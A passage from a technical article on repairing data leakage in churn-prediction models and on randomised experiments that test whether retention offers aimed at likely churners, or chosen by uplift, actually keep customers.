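The same edit would not work on the flag, because the model would have to be refitted without it. Caruana and colleagues say that removing a term from their type of model introduces no bias, because each term averages zero over the training data. That holds for the total z, but not for the probabilities when a term is very large. If the churn team centred the flag's term and then set it to zero without refitting, customers whose usage fell would get a score of 5.2% and the others 0.7%. The predictions would add up to about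 140 churners instead of 1,000.

Later writers disagree about whether the asthma repair went far enough. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) sets the asthma term to zero, which gives asthma patients an average risk, and calls this a conservative edit because their true risk may be higher. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes the same edit but also discusses adding a missing feature that is highly correlated with asthma and retraining. The new model would probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk. But if the missing feature is the care a patient received, the hospital won't know its value when deciding whether to admit them, so it would have to use the model to predict what would happen under each kind of care.

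*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) objects to patching the term at all. According to the paper, the model correctly estimated how likely a patient is to die with the usual hospital care, but its users were asking a different question. Changing the weights that looked wrong did not fix that mismatch. This is a strong objection, because care affects every patient's chance of survival, and an expert will notice only the terms whose direction looks odd. Suppose hospital treatment halves the danger of some other condition, which still slightly raises the risk of death. Its term would have the right direction but be far too small, and neither a doctor nor a direction constraint would catch the error.

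### Penalising reliance on the feature

A penalty is more flexible than a direction constraint. The analysts add to the fitting objective a penalty term that grows with the model's use of the suspect feature. In a regression, they can penalise the size of the feature's weight. The table shows the results when the penalty reduces the flag's weight to a half or a quarter of its original value and the rest of the model adjusts.

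| Flag's weight | AUC on the finished table | Score if usage fell, prediction date | Score if usage steady, prediction date | Churners predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.98 | 2.5% | 0.3% | 64 |
| Half | 0.98 | 9.8% | 2.6% | 370 |
| Quarter | 0.98 | 19.7% | 4.6% | 690 |
| Zero | 0.69 | 33.3% | 5.9% | 1,000 |

With the flag at a quarter of its original weight, the customers whose usage fell are above the 16.4% threshold again, so the company would contact the right 1,500 people. But the probabilities are still too low, and only a weight of zero corrects them. The AUC on the finished table is a poor guide to choosing the penalty because the correct model has the lowest AUC. The AUC is still 0.98 at a quarter of the original weight, falls to 0.93 below about a fifth because usage then counts for more than the flag, and drops to 0.69 only at zero. Choosing by the fitting loss would be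 worse, since the loss on the finished table is lowest with no penalty.

The penalty also applies only to the columns the analysts name. If the table includes the notes column, lowering the flag's weight makes the model more likely to use the notes instead.

Neural networks have no single weight that measures reliance on a feature, so researchers penalise an estimate of that reliance, called an attribution. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) explains that the best methods of this kind need people to mark which features are legitimate. It warns that the most popular attributions, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, can be unstable and are easy to manipulate without changing any predictions. A network could therefore receive a low penalty and still rely on the flag.

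### Random blanking in training

The analysts can also blank the flag at random while fitting the model, so that the model has to learn to predict without it. The result depends on what they replace the blanked values with.

Suppose the analysts set the flag to "no call" in a random half of the training rows. A "no call" flag is then much weaker evidence that a customer stayed, because 525 of the 1,000 churners now have one, up from 50. On the prediction date, the model gives customers whose usage fell a score of 20.9% and the others 3.2%. Setting the flag to "no call" in 90% of rows raises these scores to 31.2% and 5.4%. The scores approach the true churn rates of 33.3% and 5.9% but reach them only when every row says "no call", which amounts to deleting the column.

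Alavi obtained a similar result for a slightly different method that replaces the shortcut's value with a coin toss. In the linear model, randomising the shortcut in every training row drives its weight to zero. Randomising it in only half the rows leaves it with some weight.

Marking the blanked rows as "unknown" instead of "no call" works better. The model can then learn separate scores for customers whose flag is unknown. Because the analysts chose those rows at random, the scores are the correct 33.3% and 5.9%, apart from sampling error. In deployment, the company must mark the flag as unknown for everyone, even though its database will show no logged call. Otherwise, the model will again treat the empty flag as a favorable sign.

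A company that can mark the value as unknown for every live customer could have deleted the column instead. Marking values as unknown is more useful when a feature is legitimate in some predictions but not in others. For example, the company could use one model for both the forecast at the start of the month, with the flag unknown, and the nightly phone list, with the flag filled in.

Blanking the flag doesn't solve the proxy problem, because the model learns to use the notes column in rows where the flag is unknown but the notes aren't. The analysts would have to blank both columns in the same rows. In Alavi's photographs with eight cues, randomising four of them didn't protect against the other four. Accuracy fell by 42 points on pictures where only those other four were misleading.

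### Teaching a second model

Privileged information is information that is available during training but not when the model is used. One way to use it is to train one model with the leaky feature, then train a second model without that feature, using the first model's predictions as targets.

Khani and Liang tested a version of this called robust self-training. They fitted a model with the earrings feature to 1,000 labelled photographs, used it to label another 50,000, and trained a second model without the feature on both sets. The second model was 83.2% accurate, compared with 83.5% for the first model and 82.5% for a model trained without the feature or the first model's labels. For people wearing only earrings, the second model was 58.7% accurate and the first 33.3%. The method helped less with detecting abuse in a set of online comments.

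The churn team would gain nothing by using the flag this way. On the finished table, the first model scores the 485 customers whose usage fell and who called at 97.9%, and the 1,015 whose usage fell but who didn't call at 2.5%. The second model's only input is that usage fell, so the best it can learn is the average of those scores across all 1,500 customers, 33.3%. It would have learned the same number from the original labels.

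The teacher helped with the photographs by labelling those that had no labels. A subscription company already knows which past customers left, and the flag is only an imperfect copy of that label.

The method could also do harm. If the team used the first model to label current subscribers, whose flags are all empty, it would give them the scores of 2.5% and 0.3%, and the second model would learn from those scores. If the second model's inputs included the notes column, it would learn that edited notes go with high scores. The leak would then reach the second model through this proxy, even though the flag was never one of its inputs.

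### Which repair to use

Deleting the feature and retraining is the right repair if every remaining column contains only what the company knew on the prediction date. Otherwise, the team may have to delete one column after another, and it can't decide when to stop from the score on the finished table alone, because nobody knows in advance how well a leak-free model should do. A better stopping rule compares that score with the score on a copy of the customer table saved on the prediction date. With the notes column still in the table, the regression's AUC is 0.93 on the finished version and 0.69 on the saved one. After the team deletes the notes column too, the AUC is 0.69 on both.

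A constraint is the right fix when a legitimate feature's effect in the old records is wrong for the current decision and other evidence shows which direction is right. In churn prediction, for example, a company might always have phoned customers who complained and persuaded most of them to stay. Its records might then show that complaints lower the risk of leaving. A complaint made in May is a legitimate feature when the company decides on 1 June whom to phone, and the company could stop the model from treating it as a sign that the customer will stay. Recording who received a call would be better still, because a constraint would at most reduce the effect of complaints to zero.

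When the leak comes from later updates, as in the subscriber example, the right repair is to rebuild the table as of the prediction date. This empties both the flag and the notes column, even if nobody suspected the notes. It also keeps the legitimate part of a mixed column. For a count of complaints, rebuilding removes only those from June, while deleting the column would also lose those from April.

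None of these repairs is enough if the legitimate data contain the leak. The phrases in a tribunal judgment have no separate dates, and all were written after the decision. In the Siemens mammograms, the images revealed the batch even without the patient number. Researchers then need different data, such as claim forms written before the hearing, or scans of healthy and sick patients collected in the same way.

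## Whether an accurate model without leaks keeps more customers

If the team has rebuilt its table and the model based on "usage fell" now scores live subscribers correctly, the company can expect a third of the 1,500 flagged customers to leave within the month. It doesn't yet know how they will respond to a phone call offering a discount. The projected profit of 17,000 assumes that 30% of the customers who are about to leave will accept the offer. Several companies have tested similar campaigns by choosing at random whom to contact, and their results differ in direction as well as size.

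### Campaigns aimed at likely churners

The best evidence for prediction comes from an experiment at a telecom company that sells television, internet and phone service to more than a million households. *Target the ego or target the group*, by Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Belo, describes how the researchers built a churn model in April 2014. Its most important features included how long a household had been a customer, whether it was still under contract, and how much more it paid than the cheapest rival bundle in the area. Every month for eight months, the researchers drew a random set of likely churners and randomly chose which of them to put on the call centre's list.

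The company lost 17.2% of the likely churners who were left off the list. Being on the list reduced this rate by 1.9 percentage points. The company usually offered a deal to anyone who phoned to cancel, including households left off the list, so this reduction was in addition to any effect of that practice.

The researchers also used more than 600 million landline call records to work out which households were close to each other. Adding a likely churner's friends to the list reduced that customer's chance of leaving by another 1.3 percentage points, although the friends' own churn didn't change significantly. Calling only the likely churners raised their estimated long-term value by 2.1%, while calling both them and their friends raised it by 6.4%.

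A drop of 1.9 points from 17.2% means the calls kept about 11% of the households that would have left. Some households on the list may never have answered the phone, so the rate among those reached could be higher, but 11% is far below the conventional 30%. If the subscription company's discount also kept only 11% of the 500 churners its model flags, the campaign would lose about 1,000 instead of earning 17,000, with the same model. At the conventional values (200 for a customer who stays, 10 for the discount and 1 for the contact), the campaign needs to keep about 12% of those churners to break even. The telecom company could profit from a weaker effect if its customers were worth more relative to the cost of a call.

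Two other experiments found that contacting customers at risk of leaving helped. Godinho de Matos and colleagues summarise a 2007 study by Burez and Van den Poel of a pay-TV company that lost 15% of its customers a year. The company took the 30% of customers most likely to leave and gave them free cinema tickets, an invitation to an event or a satisfaction survey. All three reduced churn significantly, and the survey was the most profitable because it cost almost nothing.

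Ascarza, Ebbes and colleagues ran a randomised campaign involving nearly 6,000 customers of a mobile operator. According to Godinho de Matos and colleagues, the customers at risk were those whose accounts the operator would suspend unless they topped up within a week. Giving them free credit reduced churn among them and the people they were connected to. A simple rule about top-ups was enough to find the customers at risk.

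These experiments show that contacting likely churners can be better than leaving them alone. They don't show that likely churners are the best people to contact, because the companies didn't try the same offers on everyone else. They also don't show how much a more accurate churn model would have added. Measuring that would require sending the same offer to two lists of customers, one from a more accurate model and one from a less accurate one.

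### Contacts that backfire

A retention campaign can also increase churn. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) reports an experiment with 64,147 customers of a South American wireless company. Each had bought so much extra credit that a larger monthly plan would have been cheaper in each of the previous three months. The company phoned a random 54,089 of them to recommend a larger plan and offered $15 of extra credit a month for three months if they switched. It did not contact the other 10,058.

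Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers the company phoned churned, compared with 6.4% of those it left alone. The difference amounts to nearly 2,000 extra departures, more than twice the 828 customers who accepted the offer. Average spending among customers who stayed changed by the same amount in both groups, so the company didn't recover the loss from them.

Ascarza and colleagues suggest two reasons, and find support for both in the data. Most customers stay on a plan out of habit, and a call that encourages them to reconsider it may also lead them to look at competitors. The call also reminds them how much they have been overspending. These customers were not bound by a contract, whereas the pay-TV customers in Burez and Van den Poel's study would have paid a penalty for leaving before a set period ended. Godinho de Matos and colleagues think this difference may help explain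 why contact had opposite effects in the two studies.

The wireless company chose customers by how well a plan suited them, without using a churn model, so the experiment doesn't directly test targeting by risk. Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone* reports that the customers who reacted worst had variable or falling usage and high charges beyond their plan. This is relevant because falling usage is the one legitimate warning sign in the 10,000-subscriber example. A model can correctly identify these customers as likely to leave, and a badly chosen call can make them even more likely to do so.

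*Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (Sapru, 2025) reports a similar reaction among customers whom a model had rated most likely to leave. An online subscription retailer had been sending retention messages to everyone with a retention score below 0.391, about 35% of its customers. It then sent messages to a random group and checked who was still subscribed a month later. Customers with very low retention scores responded negatively, perhaps because they found the messages intrusive. A model that predicted who would respond well selected only 6.47% of customers.

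Sapru reports that this smaller list retained more customers, but the size of the gain is doubtful. The retailer didn't test the two lists against each other, so Sapru estimated the results from the experiment's records, using customers whose randomly assigned treatment matched what each list would have given them. One version of this calculation divides by the expected number of matches, so the estimate is inflated when more matches occur than expected. A corrected version divides by the actual number.

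| List | Customers messaged | Retention, simple estimate | Retention, corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by response | 6.47% | 95.8% | 93.4% |
| Chosen by low retention score | 34.69% | 92.4% | 93.0% |

The correction reduces the advantage from 3.4 points to 0.4, and Sapru gives no sample size or margin of error. The claimed 3.9% improvement over messaging nobody is even harder to believe. The new list covers only 6.47% of customers, so to produce it, a message would have had to make each of them more than 50 percentage points more likely to stay. The study is better evidence that some high-risk customers dislike being contacted than of how much a company gains by not contacting them.

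### Choosing by risk or by response

Eva Ascarza, who also worked on the plan-recommendation experiment, wrote the best-known comparison of the two kinds of targeting, *Retention Futility* (2018). She argues that the customers at highest risk "are not necessarily the best targets" and that companies should choose customers by how they respond to an offer, regardless of risk.

The American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for "Retention Futility"* describes two field experiments on customer retention. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to a random share of its renewal letters. A wireless company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit for topping up. For each experiment, Ascarza used a random forest to estimate how the offer's effect depended on a customer's characteristics and past behaviour. Choosing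 customers by their estimated response to the offer, instead of their risk of leaving, lowered churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting the customers most likely to leave increased churn.

*Ascarza's "Retention Futility"* (Grewal, 2019) makes clear that this comparison was also a simulation. Such a simulation is possible because the offers were randomised, so an analyst can take any list of customers and compare those who got the offer with those who didn't. This is much stronger evidence than a profit formula with an assumed acceptance rate, because the effect of the offer is measured. But neither organisation sent offers to a risk list and a response list side by side.

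The case study in *Why you should stop predicting customer churn and start using uplift models* also favoured uplift models. Verhelst and colleagues point out that this study and Ascarza's use only a few datasets, so they tried to work out in general when each approach should perform better.

#### When risk does better

The main problem for uplift models is noise, because each estimate combines the errors in two predicted rates. In the three-group example, the risk of leaving ranges from 5% to 50%, while uplift ranges only from −3 to 10 points. An error of five points would barely change a ranking by risk but could easily put the wrong group first in a ranking by uplift.

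In simulations by Verhelst and colleagues, ranking customers by risk tended to do better when features were weak or the offer was expensive. When features are weak, customers' estimated profits are close together, so even small errors put customers in the wrong order. The simulations also varied the error in each kind of score separately, and in almost every setting one approach did better once its error was low enough compared with the other's.

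The formula for profit shows why an expensive offer favours risk. In one of the simulated settings, a customer who stays is worth 120 if left alone but only 60 if contacted, because of the cost of the offer. A customer who leaves is worth 0 if left alone and 1 if contacted. If the customer's chance of leaving is S₀ without the offer and S₁ with it, the gain from contacting them is

120 × S₀ − 59 × S₁ − 60.

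The risk without the offer, S₀, therefore counts about twice as much as the risk with it, S₁. Uplift is S₀ − S₁, which weights them equally, so ranking by uplift gives too little weight to S₀. In another setting, a contacted customer who stays is worth 99, and the gain becomes 120 × S₀ − 98 × S₁ − 21. These weights are much closer, so uplift is a better guide. Verhelst and colleagues suggest that the cost of the offer explains the large difference between their results in the two settings.

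Risk can also be a good substitute for uplift when nearly everyone who gets the offer responds the same way. If an offer is so generous that almost nobody who receives it leaves, S₁ is close to zero for everyone and uplift is almost equal to risk. If instead nearly everyone would leave without the offer, a risk score can't separate the customers whom the offer would keep from the rest. One passage in the paper reverses this pattern, but the paper's individual simulations and conclusions support the version given here.

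The simulations assume that neither kind of score is systematically wrong, and they don't show how often real companies meet the conditions that favour risk scores.

A company can rank customers by the extra profit it expects an offer to bring, rather than by risk or uplift alone. The method in *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* does this by counting the offer's effect on churn, the customer's later spending and the offer's cost. In two field experiments, campaigns designed this way were significantly more profitable than those based on competing models. Rotterdam School of Management says in a summary of the research that how many customers a company targets matters, as well as which ones.

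### What profit measures change

Many companies have never randomised an offer, so they can only compare churn models on past data. They can replace AUC with an estimate of campaign profit, but recent evidence suggests that this rarely changes which model they should choose.

Polas compared gradient boosting and tabular foundation models on five public telecom datasets, carefully tuning the gradient boosting settings for each dataset. A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on huge numbers of artificial tables. It uses a company's labelled customers as examples and predicts for new customers without further fitting. Polas split each dataset ten times and judged the models mainly by expected maximum profit (EMP), the modelled profit per customer at the best cutoff. TabPFN-3.5 was the best of the pretrained models.

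| Dataset | Profit gain of TabPFN-3.5 over the tuned trees | Significant after correction for multiple tests | Splits in which AUC and EMP picked different winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell2Cell (US operator) | 1.9% | Yes | 0 of 10 |
| Iranian operator | 7.6% | Yes | 6 of 10 |
| Orange | 14.3% | No | 1 of 10 |
| IBM sample (fictional) | 1.0% | No | 7 of 10 |
| Maven (fictional) | 1.0% | No | 7 of 10 |

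Where one model was clearly ahead, it nearly always ranked first on both AUC and EMP. Frequent disagreements between the two metrics occurred only where the leading models were statistically tied, as in the Iranian data, where the four pretrained models all beat the tuned trees but were level with each other. Polas also retuned the trees to maximise EMP instead of AUC, which changed none of the profit gaps by more than 0.014 per customer.

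Unreliable probabilities reduced profit more than the choice of measure did. On the Orange data, a pretrained model called TabICL v2 lost 15.7% of the attainable profit because its probabilities were too low. It predicted a churn rate about 2 percentage points below the true 7.3%. Two standard recalibration methods cut the loss to 7.5% and 6.3%, which brought TabICL v2 roughly into line with the other models. The best of the tuned trees lost 8.2% before recalibration.

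*e-Profits* seems to contradict these results. Its measure, which values each customer individually, changes the ranking of six models on the IBM and Maven data. In one comparison on the IBM data, the model with the highest AUC came first or second on total profit. But among the most profitable fifth of customers, its profit was about half that of another model, CatBoost.

There are two reasons not to read this reranking as evidence that AUC picks the wrong model. *e-Profits* calls both datasets real, but they are the two fictional ones Polas tested. Polas also reproduced the reranking and found that it occurred among models whose rankings were statistically indistinguishable.

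Polas notes that the measure, as originally used, counts only customers with a predicted churn probability of at least 50%. For most customers, the study's own costs come to about 13% of the customer's value, so an offer would pay for itself at a churn probability of about 13%. A model can therefore gain or lose a lot of "profit" depending on how many of its scores reach the 50% cutoff, even if it ranks customers well.

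The AUC figures in *e-Profits* also look wrong. One boosted-tree model has a reported AUC of 0.55, yet the tenth of customers it rated most likely to leave did so at 2.8 times the average rate. That would give an AUC of about 0.62 even if the model ranked everyone else at random. The reported figures closely match what you would get by calculating AUC from the models' yes-or-no predictions instead of their scores. If they were calculated that way, the study compared its profit measure with a much cruder version of AUC.

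Neither study measures the profit of a real campaign. Polas assumes that 30% of churners accept the offer, and *e-Profits* in effect assumes that all of them do, because it credits the company with the full value of every churner it contacts. Polas checked how much such assumptions matter by trying 27 combinations of customer value, offer cost and acceptance rate. On the Cell2Cell data, the tuned trees earned 0.04 per customer in one combination and 66.8 in another. Switching to TabPFN-3.5 added 0.025 in the first and 0.007 in the second. Part of the difference in earnings arises because customers are worth five times as much in some combinations as in others. Even so, a company that doesn't know how customers will respond would learn more from testing the offer than from upgrading the model.

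### From offline scores to live results

A company that measures response still has to decide how far to trust results calculated from past data. The most direct check is to run a live test of the model that performed best on that data, and two recent studies did so.

Sapru's live test concerned shopping rewards, not retention. The retailer offered a reward to customers who spent more than a threshold, and used an uplift model to choose a lower or higher threshold for each customer. The model had beaten the alternatives on past data. In the live test, it raised revenue by 0.36% compared with giving everyone the higher threshold (p = 0.04).

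In *LCM-Promo*, Midavaine, Fok and colleagues (2026) describe a test at the food-delivery company iFood, which wanted to win back users who had stopped ordering. They adapted a language model to predict how large a discount each user would need. For a month, iFood chose discounts with the new model for 10% of these users in Brazil and with the old forecasting method for the other 90%. Both methods used the same budget limit and allocation procedure. With the new model, the share of users who ordered was 1% higher in relative terms, and promotions cost 6% less. iFood then introduced the model for all its lapsed users.

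The offline results had been less encouraging. On data from an earlier randomised trial, the new model roughly matched an uplift random forest on two measures and did worse on a third. Midavaine and colleagues treated these results only as a reason to go ahead with a live test. The offline data covered a single fixed promotion, while the live system chose among many. The live system could also divide users into more than 1,000 groups, compared with about 50 under the old method, and an offline score for one promotion couldn't measure that advantage.

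Neither study shows how well offline scores predict business results. Both companies tested their new model against an existing or fixed policy and never tested the offline runner-up live, so the random forest might have done just as well at iFood. To find out whether models with better offline scores retain more customers, a company would have to run several models live and compare their ranking by offline score with their ranking by customers retained.

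A larger study, *Learning from Many Experiments* (Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer, 2026), suggests why models based on customer records may miss much of what matters. It analysed 140 text-message campaigns that a Middle Eastern telecom company ran over 96 weeks, covering about 580,000 customers. In nearly every campaign, the company left out a random group of eligible customers, so the researchers could follow how the same people responded to different offers over time.

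About two-thirds of the variation in the campaigns' effects came from lasting differences between customers that the recorded features didn't explain. Two subscribers with the same usage, plan and payment history could respond quite differently, and the company could learn this only from their past responses. In a test on held-out data, using these responses to help choose customers increased revenue while contacting far fewer people. The gain was modest on average but exceeded 10% in some campaigns. About 80% of the gain came from differences that the features didn't capture.

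Ebbes and colleagues also found that the more often the company contacted customers, the less they responded, and that their responsiveness recovered only slowly. An unnecessary offer therefore wastes the discount and can also make the next offer less effective. The study measured revenue, not churn, so its figures may not apply to retention. But they suggest that a more accurate churn model built from the same columns would leave most of the variation in response unexplained.

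### When risk is a good enough guide

An accurate churn model is most reliable for deciding which customers not to contact. An offer can't save a customer who was going to stay anyway, so its uplift can't exceed the customer's risk of leaving. At the conventional values, an offer needs an uplift of at least 5.5 points to pay for itself, so nobody with a risk below 5.5% is worth contacting. The 8,500 subscribers whose usage held steady have a risk of 5.9%. To break even, the discount would have to keep about 93% of those who would otherwise leave, so the company can rule this group out without an experiment.

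The company can't be as sure about the 1,500 subscribers whose usage fell. Their risk is high enough for an offer to be profitable, but that was also true of the high-risk group in the three-group example, and almost nobody in that group could be persuaded. The cheapest safeguard is to contact a random half of the risk list and leave the other half alone for the first month. If the offer keeps 30% of churners, as assumed in the formula, 23.3% of the contacted customers will leave, compared with 33.3% of the others. With 750 customers in each half, the standard error of that difference is about 2.3 points, so the company could easily distinguish this result from no effect. If the offer works as assumed, the test costs 8,500 in lost profit. If it has no effect, leaving half the list alone saves 5,750.

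This small test is enough when the company only needs to know whether using its risk list is profitable. It suits a company with few customers, weak features or an expensive offer, because an uplift model is likely to do worse than a churn model under those conditions. If the test shows a clear profit, the company can keep using the list and leave out a smaller random group each month to check whether customers' responses have changed.

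Finding a better list requires a much larger randomised campaign that includes customers at every level of risk where an offer could be profitable. This is most worthwhile when customers can leave at any time, when the offer might prompt them to compare prices, or when the riskiest customers may already have decided to leave. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the telecom company's 1.9 points, a company would need about 6,000 customers in each group, and several times that to learn how the effect differs between kinds of customer. The subscription company flags only 1,500 people a month, so it would have to combine many months of results, or settle for the risk list and a simple check that contacting the people on it does more good than harm.
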